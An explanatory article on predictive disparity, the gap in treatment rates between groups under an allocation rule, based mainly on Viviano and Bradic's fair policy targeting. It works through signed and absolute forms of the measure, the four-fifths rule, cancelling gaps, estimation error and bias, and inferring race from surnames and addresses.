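# Predictive disparity in treatment decisions: what differences in treatment rates show about unfairness

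## Treatment rules and the groups they are compared across

Predictive disparity is the difference between two groups in the probability of receiving a treatment. A treatment can be a medical procedure, a place on a training course, a tax audit, or anything else that an authority gives to some people and not to others. If an employment office offers training to 50% of unemployed men and 30% of unemployed women, the predictive disparity between men and women is 20 percentage points. Economists and statisticians use predictive disparity as one measure of how unfair a way of allocating treatment is. The term comes from *Fair Policy Targeting*, in which Viviano and Bradic (2023) work out how a decision-maker might choose an allocation that is efficient and as fair as possible.

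Calculating the difference in treatment rates between groups takes little more than counting. Judging what the difference shows about unfairness is harder, because it can arise in several ways and can mean different things for the people in each group.

### Assigning a treatment is different from making a prediction

A treatment rule, written π, gives each person a probability of treatment, from 0 to 1, based on recorded characteristics. Economists often call it a policy. The employment office could offer a place to everyone who has been out of work for more than a year and to no one else, in which case every probability is 0 or 1. It could also run a lottery that gives the long-term unemployed a 60% chance of a place and everyone else a 10% chance.

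Viviano and Bradic test their method on 335 finalists for an entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates in North America, 26% of them women. One kind of rule they consider scores applicants by a weighted sum of their sex, interview mark and school rank, and admits anyone whose score reaches a threshold. The programme can admit at most 150 people. Budgets commonly cap the number of places in this way, and a law may forbid any use of sex or race. Viviano and Bradic handle such limits by restricting the rules the decision-maker may choose from.

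The study of how to choose these rules from data is fairly young. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the econometric side of the field, Opocher (2026) traces it to a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski, which treated the choice of an intervention as a problem in statistical decision theory. Researchers who take this approach judge a rule by the welfare it produces.

A treatment rule differs from a prediction, although the same machine-learning methods often produce both. A prediction estimates something about a person, such as whether they will still be unemployed next year, without changing their prospects. Offering a course is meant to change those prospects, and what matters is by how much. The course may not help someone who is almost certain to stay out of work, but it may help someone with middling prospects a lot. According to *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable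 Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), the purpose of standard classification is to replicate historical patterns, whereas the purpose of policy learning, which means fitting a treatment rule to data, is to bring about better outcomes. COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, makes predictions. Its scores become part of a treatment rule once a court uses them to decide what happens to a defendant.

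Tailoring a rule to people's differences can also make it treat groups differently. Bearth and colleagues imagine an office with two programmes, where women benefit more from vocational training and men from computer courses. A rule designed only to get people into jobs will send every woman to vocational training and every man to computer courses. The designer may find this result unacceptable even though the rule works as intended.

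### What the records contain, and what they leave out

The data contain four variables for each person. The sensitive attribute, S, is the characteristic across which the analyst judges fairness, such as sex or race. With two groups, S = 1 marks the group that the analyst regards as disadvantaged and S = 0 marks the other. This label is a judgement made before the analysis, and the formulas don't test it. The covariates, X, are the other characteristics that a treatment rule may use, such as schooling or months out of work. D equals 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, which in the running example is whether the person had a job a year later.

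D records what happened to people in the past under whatever procedure the office then followed, while π is the rule under examination and may never have been used anywhere.

The potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome the same person would have without it. Their difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the effect of the treatment on that person. Researchers can't observe this difference for any individual, because they can't see what would have happened to someone who took the course if that person had not taken it. They can check a forecast of unemployment against what later happens, but they can't check in the same way whether a person should have had a place. They can still estimate average effects if the treatment was assigned at random, or if it was as good as random among people with the same X and S.

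### What a rule gains for each group

With potential outcomes in hand, Viviano and Bradic define the welfare that a rule produces for group s as

W_s(π) = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) π(X, S) | S = s].

This quantity is the group's average of each member's treatment effect multiplied by the probability that the rule treats them. Someone the rule never treats contributes nothing, even if the course would have helped them a lot. Someone with a 60% chance of a place contributes 60% of their effect, and someone the course would harm lowers the average.

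Suppose the course raises the chance of having a job a year later from 25% to 45% for people who have been out of work for more than a year (the long-term unemployed), and from 50% to 54% for everyone else. Within each group, these chances are the same for men and women. Half the men registered with the office are long-term unemployed, compared with 30% of the women. The office gives a place to every long-term unemployed person and to nobody else.

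| | Men (S = 0) | Women (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment rate | 50% | 30% |
| In work a year later, with no programme | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| In work a year later, under the rule | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Group welfare, W_s(π) | 10 points | 6 points |

The course is worth 20 points to each person who receives it. Half the men and 30% of the women receive it, so the average benefit is 10 points across all men and 6 points across all women.

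The rule in this example does not use sex, but it still treats men more often because the covariate it does use differs between men and women. Bearth and colleagues call it naive to expect that deleting the sensitive attribute will remove such disparities, because any remaining covariate that correlates with the attribute can bring them back.

Group welfare, as defined here, is a group's gain over what would have happened with no programme, not how well off the group ends up. Women in the table gain less than men but finish slightly more likely to have a job, because they started with a higher chance. The "policy value" that Bearth and colleagues maximise is typically the expected outcome itself, which would correspond to the third row of the table, so readers comparing welfare figures from different papers have to check which measure each one uses. Viviano and Bradic interpret welfare on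 an intention-to-treat basis, so the effect is that of assigning someone a place, averaged over those who take it up and those who do not.

The welfare of the whole population is the average of W_0 and W_1, weighted by group size. In the entrepreneurship data, women's gains get a weight of about a quarter, so a rule that maximises population welfare can neglect them. Viviano and Bradic calculate welfare separately for each group to make such neglect visible.

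All of this assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. A training scheme could violate this assumption if its graduates took jobs that other unemployed people would otherwise have found. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) extends fair policy targeting to environmental policies, where treating one unit can affect the outcomes of others. For its simulations, the paper still reports the welfare of each of two groups and the absolute difference between them.

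### Comparing groups as they are, or people as they might have been

For the rule in the table, predictive disparity is 20 points, and the welfare disparity (W_0 minus W_1) is 4 points. The first figure is relevant to the objection that women get fewer places, and the second to the objection that women get less out of the scheme. Bearth and colleagues, borrowing terms from earlier work, call a concern with the assignment itself "action fairness" and a concern with the outcomes that follow from it "value fairness". In their view, the choice between them is up to the decision-maker.

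Both figures nevertheless belong to one family, which Viviano and Bradic call distributional. A distributional measure compares the groups with the covariates they actually have. It depends on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, so it can be estimated accurately from a large enough sample, although for welfare this requires the condition already mentioned about how people came to be treated. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, is the best-known member of the family and requires the treatment to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. With two groups and a single treatment, this means equal treatment rates, and predictive disparity measures how far a rule is from statistical parity. Where an office runs several programmes, as in the Swiss data that Bearth and colleagues analyse, parity requires equal rates for each programme.

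Bearth and colleagues call this family "observational", but warn that they are not referring to the usual contrast between observational data and experiments.

Counterfactual criteria depend on what would have happened if a person's sensitive attribute had been different, which no record contains. For example, if a woman who applied for a place had been a man, she might have taken no career break, so her months out of work would be different too. Changing only the sex recorded in her file and running the rule again therefore doesn't show whether she would have got a place as a man. To account for this, Viviano and Bradic write X(s) for the covariates a person would have under attribute s, and Y(d, s) for the outcome under treatment d and attribute s. Their own counterfactual criterion, counterfactual envy, concerns whether a group would be better off on average with the other group's covariates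 and treatment rule. Estimating it requires assumptions about the sensitive attribute itself that the distributional measures don't need.

A criterion belongs to the counterfactual family if it relies on an imagined change in the sensitive attribute. Welfare disparity also uses potential outcomes, but it falls outside this family because those outcomes concern a change of treatment, which an office can make and an experiment can randomise.

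Viviano and Bradic use "incentive compatibility" for the average amount that a group's members would gain by reporting the wrong sex to the office. This gain is zero if the rule ignores sex. They reasonably class the measure as distributional because misreporting changes only the entry that the rule reads and not the applicant's history, though the measure resembles a counterfactual one.

### The name, and a criterion with nearly the same name

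Viviano and Bradic first circulated their article in May 2020, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published it online in January 2023. They call the same quantity "prediction disparity" in the heading of its formal definition, "predictive disparity" in the empirical application, and "statistical disparity" in a later table of simulation results.

The word "predictive" is not very apt, since the measure does not forecast anyone's outcome. The article introduces the measure as the example based on "policy predictions", meaning the outputs of the treatment rule. Much of the fairness literature developed around classification, where a model's output is a prediction, and the word seems to have come from there.

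The greater risk of confusion is with *predictive parity*. In the supplement to their article, Viviano and Bradic (2022) define this separately, for rules that assign treatment with certainty or not at all, and note that Kasy and Abebe, among others, had discussed it before. It looks only at the people whom the rule treats, and compares their outcomes. Write μ_s for the average of Y(1) among the treated members of group s, and μ for its average among everyone the rule treats. The measure for group s is then

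P_s(π) = |μ_s − μ|,

the size of the gap between the two averages. When it is zero, treatment is followed by the same average outcome in both groups.

The training example satisfies predictive parity, even though the treatment rates differ by 20 points. Everyone who gets a place has been out of work for more than a year, and 45% of both the men and the women who get one have a job a year later. Conversely, an office could treat the same share of men and women and find that the treated men did much better. Checking predictive parity requires data on outcomes, but predictive disparity can be calculated before anyone has finished the course.

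Even "predictive parity" has no single settled meaning. In the preprint of the article, Viviano and Bradic (2020) defined it as an equal average *effect* of treatment, rather than an equal average outcome, among the treated members of each group, and added that other definitions were possible. If the long-term unemployed women in the example had started with a 35% chance of a job instead of 25%, and still reached 45% with the course, there would be parity under the supplement's definition but not under the preprint's, because the treated women would have gained 10 points and the treated men 20.

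## Choosing between the signed and the absolute difference

Predictive disparity has a signed and an absolute form, and an analyst who minimises one can end up with a very different treatment rule from an analyst who minimises the other. The signed form is

C(π) = E[π(X, S) | S = 0] − E[π(X, S) | S = 1].

The first term is the average probability of treatment in group 0, and the second is the average in group 1, the disadvantaged group. Each average is its group's treatment rate, so C(π) is positive when the rule treats the disadvantaged group less often. C(π) ranges from −1 to +1. The absolute difference, |C(π)|, drops the sign and ranges from 0 to 1.

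The employment office's lottery gives the long-term unemployed a 60% chance of a place and everyone else a 10% chance. Half the men are long-term unemployed, so the men's treatment rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Of the women, 30% are long-term unemployed, so their rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. C is therefore +0.10, half the gap that results when the office treats all the long-term unemployed and nobody else. Although the lottery ignores sex, the analyst has to average over men and women separately to calculate C.

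Neither the signed nor the absolute difference uses the outcome, Y, or the record of past treatment, D. Each therefore has the same value for an office that gives its places to the people who would gain most and an office that chooses people at random, as long as the two offices treat the same share of men and the same share of women.

### Three ways to fill 510 places

Suppose 600 men (S = 0) and 400 women (S = 1) compete for 510 places, and the office is considering three rules that would each fill every place.

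| Rule | Men with a place | Women with a place | Signed disparity | Absolute disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 (55%) | 180 (45%) | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 222 (37%) | 288 (72%) | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| E | 306 (51%) | 204 (51%) | 0 | 0 |

Rule B has the lowest C, at −0.35, so we choose it if we minimise C. If we minimise |C| instead, we choose rule E, with A second and B last.

Moving one place from a man to a woman lowers C by 1/600 + 1/400, or about 0.42 percentage points, whatever the current allocation. It takes 24 such moves to get from rule A's totals to rule E's, and another 84 to reach rule B's. Under the signed difference, each move counts as an equal improvement. If the office had no other constraint, it would minimise C by continuing past rule B until all 400 women had a place and the men had the remaining 110, where C is −0.82.

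In practice, minimising the signed difference requires some other limit. Viviano and Bradic minimise unfairness only among Pareto-optimal rules, meaning those for which no available alternative makes one group better off without making the other worse off. Even with that limit, minimising the signed difference produced rules well past parity in some of their simulations.

### What each form commits its user to

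To use the signed form, an analyst must first decide which group is disadvantaged, and the choice of rule can depend entirely on that decision. If the analyst had labelled men as group 1, A would have scored −0.10 and B +0.35, and the analyst would have picked A by minimising C. The absolute disparities would have stayed the same.

The signed difference also gives parity no special status. Going from a 10-point gap in favour of men to no gap counts as much as going from no gap to a 10-point gap in favour of women. The office may want this if it set up the course because women had been shut out of training for years, since it may then see a higher treatment rate for women as the purpose of the scheme. But "unfairness" is then a poor name for the quantity, because few people would say that a rule favouring women is less unfair than a rule with no gap. It makes more sense to read C as the extent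 to which a rule favours men.

Viviano and Bradic note that the absolute form treats the two groups symmetrically. Choosing it is also a value judgment, because it counts a 10-point gap against women the same as one against men, whatever the groups' history or position outside the scheme. The absolute form also hides the direction of the gap, so someone who knows only that a rule has an absolute disparity of 0.10 can't tell whether men or women get more places. An office can easily fix this by publishing the signed figure, even if it chooses its rule by the absolute form.

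The choice can matter with real data. When Viviano and Bradic let their rules for the entrepreneurship programme use sex, interview mark and school rank, minimising the signed form gave a rule under which an estimated 37.4% of women and 18.0% of men would work in a startup after the programme ended. Minimising the absolute form gave 35.1% and 23.5%. With more covariates, the estimates for women were nearly the same under the two forms, at 43.2% and 43.3%.

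An auditor may use the signed difference without wanting to favour either group. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, study prediction models that perform about equally well overall but score particular people differently. They minimise and then maximise the signed disparity over all such models. This gives the range of disparities possible without much loss of performance, and the auditor can compare the model in use with that range. Absolute values would remove the direction of the disparities, so a range from −0.35 to +0.10 would become one from 0 to 0.35. Using this method, they found that the risk tool COMPAS produced larger disparities between black and white defendants than any of the comparable models. For a decision-maker looking for a better model, they minimise the absolute disparity instead.

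Coston and colleagues also describe a measure that uses only the disadvantaged group's treatment rate. In the training example, this is the women's rate, which the office would try to raise. As long as the office fills all 510 places, this measure ranks rules as C does, since the women's rate then determines the men's. The rankings can differ if places can stay empty. If the office started from rule A and withdrew 84 places from men without giving them to anyone, the men's rate would fall to 41% and C to −0.04. The signed difference would rank this result above even rule E, although the women's rate would still be 45%.

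### Stopping at parity

An office might want to name a disadvantaged group without rewarding a rule for going past parity. One way to do this, offered here as an illustration and not as something Viviano and Bradic propose, is to minimise

max(C(π), 0),

which equals C when C is positive and zero otherwise. Rule A scores 0.10, while B and E both score zero. The office then has to choose between B and E on other grounds, such as the welfare they produce.

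This one-sided form won't satisfy someone who thinks rule B is unfair to men, because gaps against men don't affect the score. The office could instead count those gaps at a reduced weight. Rule B would then score better than rule A if the weight were below 0.10/0.35, or two-sevenths, and worse if it were above. Choosing a weight makes explicit a judgement that is implicit in the other forms. The weight is one in the absolute form, zero in the one-sided form, and in effect negative in the signed form, where a gap against men improves the score.

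### When the treatment is a burden

Everything so far assumes that people want the treatment. Suppose instead that a tax authority audits 2% of group 0 and 4% of group 1. C is −0.02, and an analyst who minimised it would prefer this rule to one that audited both groups equally, and would like it even better if the authority audited more of the disadvantaged group. For an audit, or for detention before trial, the analyst should therefore reverse the sign and minimise

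−C(π) = E[π(X, S) | S = 1] − E[π(X, S) | S = 0].

Coston and colleagues write their measure of statistical parity this way round. That suits a score for the risk of reoffending, where a high score counts against the person. A reader who interpreted a disparity of −0.02 from their work by the convention in *Fair Policy Targeting* would misidentify the group with the higher average.

The absolute difference is the same whether the treatment is a benefit or a burden, which is useful when it is partly both. Some unemployed people would welcome a compulsory training course, while others would attend only to keep their unemployment payments. If the mix of the two differs between men and women, it isn't clear which sign the analyst should use. The absolute difference avoids that choice, but a 10-point gap in enrolment may still mean either that women are missing out or that they are avoiding a burden.

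### Differences and ratios

Both forms of predictive disparity subtract one treatment rate from the other, but an analyst could instead divide one by the other. The four-fifths rule, the best-known test of selection rates in the United States, uses such a ratio. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging how employers select staff. As worded by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Agencies will generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of "adverse impact", and will generally not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence.

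Rule A passes this test, because 45/55 is 0.82. Rule B fails, because the rate for men is 0.51 of the rate for women (37/72). A scheme that accepted 4% of men and 2% of women would also fail, because 2/4 is 0.5, although its gap would be only 2 points, compared with 10 for rule A. In general, if the highest rate is r, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to 0.2r, which is 11 points when r is 55% and 0.8 points when r is 4%.

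The difference shows more clearly than the ratio how many people a gap affects. If the 400 women had the same treatment rate as the men, 40 more of them would get a place under rule A, and eight more would in the small scheme. The ratio is more useful for comparing one person's chances with another's. In the small scheme, a woman has half the chance that a man has. A limit in percentage points can also be far too lenient when a treatment is rare. If a scheme accepts 4% of men, the gap in their favour can't exceed 4 points, even if it accepts no women.

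Unlike the size of the difference, the ratio depends on whether the analyst counts the people who were treated or those who weren't. In the audit example, the authority audits 2% of one group and 4% of the other, a ratio of 0.5, which fails the four-fifths test. It leaves 98% and 96% alone, a ratio of 0.98, which passes. The difference is 2 points in both cases, with opposite signs. The test also makes sense only for things people want to be selected for, because it treats the group with the lowest rate as the one that may have suffered. Applying it directly to audits would single out the wrong group.

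An analyst who prefers a ratio doesn't have to give up the mathematical convenience of a difference. Viviano and Bradic can minimise C with standard optimisation software because it is linear in π. A ratio is not linear, but a limit on a ratio can be. Women's rate is at least four-fifths of men's exactly when

0.8 × E[π(X, S) | S = 0] − E[π(X, S) | S = 1] ≤ 0.

This is a weighted difference with weights of 0.8 and −1, which Coston and colleagues' general formula allows. The left-hand side is −0.01 for rule A, so the rule only just passes. A second condition, with the groups exchanged, protects the men.

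The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, even in employment law. Under the EEOC's text, a smaller difference may still constitute adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if 50 men and 50 women apply, selection rates of 4% and 2% mean that two men and one woman are selected, and selecting one more woman would close the gap.

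The rule's legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on the federal law against employment discrimination, which also covers training programmes. It concluded that the 1978 guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent and so pushed them to take race into account. The Office of Personnel Management has since issued a rule removing references to the guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review.

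The law also matters to an American office that wants to reduce a gap. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. It also requires people who challenge a practice to point to an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, and the search that Coston and colleagues propose for auditors could help to find one. But it counts even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, if the groups in the example were races instead of sexes, an office that switched from rule A to rule E to equalise treatment rates could be discriminating. Anyone who minimises a difference in treatment rates between races faces this problem, whether they use the signed or the absolute difference.

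### More than two groups

C compares two groups, so an analyst with more than two must choose which comparisons to make. Suppose a scheme treats 60% of group F, 50% of group G and 30% of group H, and the groups are equally large. One option is to compare each group with everyone else. H is then 25 points behind, since the other two average 55%. G is 5 points ahead, since the other two average 45%, but this hides that members of G are less likely to be treated than members of F.

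Another option is to take the highest rate minus the lowest, here 30 points. With two groups this equals |C|, so it naturally extends the absolute form to more groups, but it doesn't reflect the rates in between. G's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60% without changing the result. The four-fifths rule avoids this by comparing every group's rate with the highest. G passes with a ratio of 0.83 and H fails with 0.5. Like the absolute form, the rule doesn't require naming a disadvantaged group in advance, but unlike that form, it shows which groups fall short.

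The signed difference is harder to extend to more than two groups. The analyst could compare one disadvantaged group with one other group, but that leaves out the rest. Averaging the signed gaps between each group and the whole population doesn't work either, because the gaps always add up to zero when weighted by group size.

Groups can also overlap. The 1978 guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic categories. Suppose a scheme treats 60% of white men and black women, and 40% of white women and black men. If the four groups are the same size, the treatment rate is 50% for men, women, black applicants and white applicants. The 20-point gaps appear only when the analyst looks at sex and race together.

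### Gaps that cancel out

Signed gaps can also offset each other across places. Suppose two offices run the 510-place scheme, each with 300 men and 200 women registered. The northern office treats 61% of its men and 41% of its women, and the southern office does the reverse. Altogether 306 men and 204 women get a place, as under rule E. The signed gaps are +0.20 and −0.20, so their average is zero. Taking the absolute value of that average doesn't help, because the gaps have already cancelled. The analyst has to take the absolute value of each office's gap before averaging, which gives 0.20.

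Whether the cancellation is a problem depends on whether people can choose which office to apply to. A woman who can apply only in the north gains nothing from more generous decisions in the south. If everyone could apply to either office, she would have less reason to complain.

There can also be an overall gap when neither office has one. Suppose that one office has 400 men and 100 women and treats 70% of each, while the other has 200 men and 300 women and treats 32% of each. They still fill 510 places between them. Overall, 57% of men and 42% of women get a place, because a larger share of the women are registered at the office with fewer places. An analyst would need to look at both the total and the separate offices to see that women are treated less often overall even though each office treats men and women at the same rate.

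Stages of a selection process can offset each other in the same way. A written test might favour men and an interview favour women, leaving the final rates equal, even though women who failed the test never reached the interview. Under the "bottom line" provision of the 1978 guidelines, the EEOC and the other agencies would not usually examine the separate stages if the overall process showed no adverse impact.

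Cancellation can even occur within a single scheme if the office chooses its rule at random. Coston and colleagues allow this, and define the disparity of the mixture as the average of the disparities of the models in it, weighted by their probabilities. If the office picks rule A with probability 7/9 and rule B with probability 2/9, the average treatment rate is 51% for both men and women, and C is zero. But once the office has drawn a rule, there is a gap of 10 points against women under A or 35 points against men under B. The draw may be acceptable to people who care about equal chances, but not to those who care about who is actually on the course.

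One precaution in all these cases is to calculate the absolute gap for each office, stage or rule before averaging. However, small offices will show some gap by chance even if they favour nobody. Averaging tends to cancel these chance gaps if they are signed, but not if they are absolute.

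## Estimating the difference and the data it needs

A sample can show a gap between two groups even when the treatment rule has none. An analyst therefore needs an estimate of predictive disparity and some idea of how far chance could have moved it. If the sample contains n₀ members of group 0 and n₁ members of group 1, the estimate is

Ĉ(π) = (1/n₀) Σ π(Xᵢ, Sᵢ) over people with Sᵢ = 0, minus (1/n₁) Σ π(Xᵢ, Sᵢ) over people with Sᵢ = 1.

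This is C(π) with the sample's averages in place of the population's.

Before calculating anything, the analyst has to fix the population. The employment office that gives a place to every long-term unemployed person and to nobody else has a gap of 20 points among everyone registered, but no gap at all among the long-term unemployed. The next step is to find out which group each sampled person belongs to. The analyst then runs the rule on each person's file, notes the probability of treatment, averages these probabilities within each group and subtracts. The last step is to attach an interval, using the standard error

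SE = √(v₀/n₀ + v₁/n₁),

where v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the treatment probabilities within each group. In a reasonably large sample, a 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it.

### A known rule or a record of decisions

An analyst who doesn't have the rule can replace π with D, the record of who received the treatment. The result describes what the office did, including any exceptions caseworkers made and any mistakes. An auditor who wants to know whether staff departed from the official rule in one group's favour should calculate both figures.

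The two also differ in precision when the rule involves a lottery. For the office's lottery, with chances of 60% and 10%, a sample of 600 men and 400 women gives a standard error of 1.5 points if the analyst averages the probabilities. The standard error is 2.9 points if the analyst counts the places people won, because the draw adds noise. If everyone had the same 51% chance, the gap in probabilities would be zero in every sample, but the gap in places won would typically be two or three points in one direction or the other.

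### Which conditions the measure avoids

Viviano and Bradic write that predictive disparity, signed or absolute, does not "impose conditions on the distribution of the sensitive attribute". They contrast it with counterfactual envy, which requires the attribute to be unconfounded. That requirement is hard to meet for race, because parents' characteristics influence a child's race and may also influence the child's schooling and neighbourhood. Such confounding does not affect a difference in treatment rates, and if the rule is known, neither does the way the office chose people for treatment in the past.

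To estimate the difference, the analyst must know who belongs to which group or have a good proxy for membership. The sample must also include a reasonable number of people from each group. The theorems in *Fair Policy Targeting* assume that each group's share of the population lies between δ and 1 − δ for some fixed δ above zero. If only seven people in a sample of 335 were women and the treatment rate were 45%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 37 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

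The sample must also represent the population that the analyst wants to judge. Viviano and Bradic state this in the 2021 version of their article as the assumption that the people in the data are independent draws from one distribution. For predictive disparity, the sample only needs to represent each group separately, because the formula averages over women and men separately. Sampling extra women therefore does no harm and can make the estimate more precise.

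Uneven sampling within a group distorts the estimated gap. Suppose the employment office's data cover only people who attended an interview, and long-term unemployed women attended half as often as everyone else. They would make up 18% of the women in the data instead of 30%, and the gap would appear to be 32 points instead of 20. If the analyst knows the attendance rates, weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of attending corrects the error. This kind of selection can cause further problems for counterfactual criteria.

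### What 335 people can show

The 335 finalists in the entrepreneurship data include about 87 women and 248 men. With 150 places, the overall treatment rate is about 0.45. If the rate is near that in both groups, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/87 + 1/248)) ≈ 0.062,

and a 95% interval spans about 12 points on either side. A measured gap of 10 points in favour of men would be compatible with anything from 22 points in favour of men to 2 points in favour of women.

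About three-quarters of the variance comes from the smaller group, the women. Ten times as many men would reduce the standard error only to 0.054. The analyst would need about 2,000 finalists, with the same mix of men and women, to narrow the interval to 5 points either side.

As a description of how the programme treated these particular finalists, the 10-point gap has no sampling error. The interval matters when the 335 finalists stand in for future applicants, or when someone asks whether a fair draw could have produced the gap. If the programme had drawn 150 of the 335 names at random, the gap would also have had a standard deviation of about 0.062.

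### Why the absolute gap comes out too high

When the true gap is zero, chance errors cancel on average in the signed estimate but not in the absolute one. For a normally distributed error, the absolute estimate averages

0.062 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.05,

where π is, for once, the number 3.14. An analyst with data like these would therefore find an absolute gap of 5 points on average where none exists. The bias fades as the true gap grows. A true gap of 5 points would appear as 6.5 on average, and one of 10 points as 10.3.

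Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same bias affects most of the measures analysts use to summarise differences across several groups. They studied differences in how well prediction models perform, but the argument also applies to treatment rates. The bias can be very large when the groups are small. If ten groups of 50 people all had a true treatment rate of 45%, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would still average about 22 percentage points.

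Their remedy is to subtract the part of the variance across groups that sampling error would produce. For two groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. A measured gap of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 6.2 points gives 0.0025 − 0.0038, which is negative, so there is no sign of a gap beyond what chance would produce.

Lum and colleagues also warn against the usual bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the measure. Resampling adds more noise, which pushes the measure up again, and the resulting intervals often miss the true value. In a widely used dataset on incomes, they found significant differences between groups with the ordinary measures but not with their corrected one. With two groups, the analyst can avoid the problem more simply by calculating the interval for the signed gap, then converting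 it to an interval for the absolute gap. For example, an interval from −7 to +17 points becomes 0 to 17.

### When the same data choose the rule

The standard error above applies to a rule the analyst chose before seeing the data. It is too optimistic for a rule the analyst picked because it had the lowest estimated disparity. Suppose 20 rules have a true disparity of zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.062. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about −12 points on average, so the analyst would report that the rule favours women when it actually favours nobody. Real candidate rules overlap, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker, but an analyst fitting a rule may search far more than 20.

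Viviano and Bradic therefore need a bound on M, the largest error across all available rules. This is called a uniform bound. The true disparity of the chosen rule is at most its estimate plus M. Its estimate is no higher than the best rule's, because the analyst chose the rule with the lowest estimate. The best rule's estimate is in turn at most its true disparity plus M. The chosen rule's regret, the amount by which its true disparity exceeds the best rule's, is therefore at most 2M.

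For predictive disparity, Viviano and Bradic prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2γ, regret is no more than

c₀√(v/n) + c₀√(log(2/γ)/n).

Here n is the sample size, c₀ is a constant, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of people whom the rules could divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For rules that compare a weighted sum of three variables with a threshold, v is at most four. The comparison is with the least unfair Pareto-optimal rule, so the theorem also requires the conditions for estimating welfare, including that past treatment was as good as random given X and S. In their supplement, Viviano and Bradic extend the result to the absolute form, because |Ĉ| can't be further from |C| than Ĉ is from C.

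The theorem doesn't give a value for c₀, so an office with 335 records can't use it to calculate an error in percentage points. It does show that the bound halves when the sample is four times as large. To get a figure, the office can fit its rule on half the data and estimate the disparity on the other half, where the ordinary standard error applies. With only 168 people in that half, though, the interval would extend about 17 points either side of the estimate.

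No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general. To prove this, Viviano and Bradic construct a population in which the treatment affects nobody, so every rule is Pareto-optimal. People fall into several types, and members of group 1 are slightly more common in some types than in others. The best rule treats only the types where they are more common. If the differences are as small as about 1/√n, no method can reliably identify those types from the data, so any method will sometimes choose wrongly. The proof covers rules that ignore the sensitive attribute. Estimates of counterfactual envy can converge more slowly than 1/√n.

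### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't know which group people belong to, sometimes for legal reasons. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give the example of American credit card and car loan companies, which must show that they don't discriminate by race but can't require applicants to state their race. Regulators have instead inferred race from names and addresses. The federal consumer finance regulator used such estimates to support a $98 million fine against a car lender.

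The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(place | race) × P(race).

Suppose 12% of the population is Black, a surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are five times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying the initial odds of 12:88 by three and by five gives odds of 180:88, or a probability of 67%, that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for broad categories. The census category "Asian",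 for example, includes people of Indian and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

Even accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong gap if the analyst assigns each person to a group whenever the probability passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. With a threshold of one half, the analyst labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and finds a gap of 100 points.

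The alternative is to count each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. In this example, weighting gives the correct 40 points because neighbours all receive the same decision. Weighting is correct whenever people with the same name and address have the same treatment rate whatever their race. It understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours, and overstates it if the group does better. In Chen and colleagues' second example, a lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but thresholding gives 46 and weighting by the same probabilities gives 18.

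Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone for about 17 million real mortgage applications that recorded race, and compared the results. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates, while weighting understated them. Weighting also understated a gap by more than half in North Carolina's voter records, where McCartan and colleagues could check against self-reported race. The gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 points, and weighting estimated it at 24.1.

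McCartan and colleagues reached 48.5 points by assuming instead that, among people of the same race living in the same place, surnames don't help to predict the outcome. This assumption would fail if decision-makers discriminated by name. A simpler check is to compare the average probability of belonging to a group with the group's true share. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that the error may be substantial when the two differ.

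An auditor who has the rule itself is in a better position. If the rule doesn't use race, people with the same covariates have the same probability of treatment. Weighting is then correct as long as the auditor's estimates of race account for every covariate the rule uses, so names and addresses alone aren't enough if the rule also uses income.

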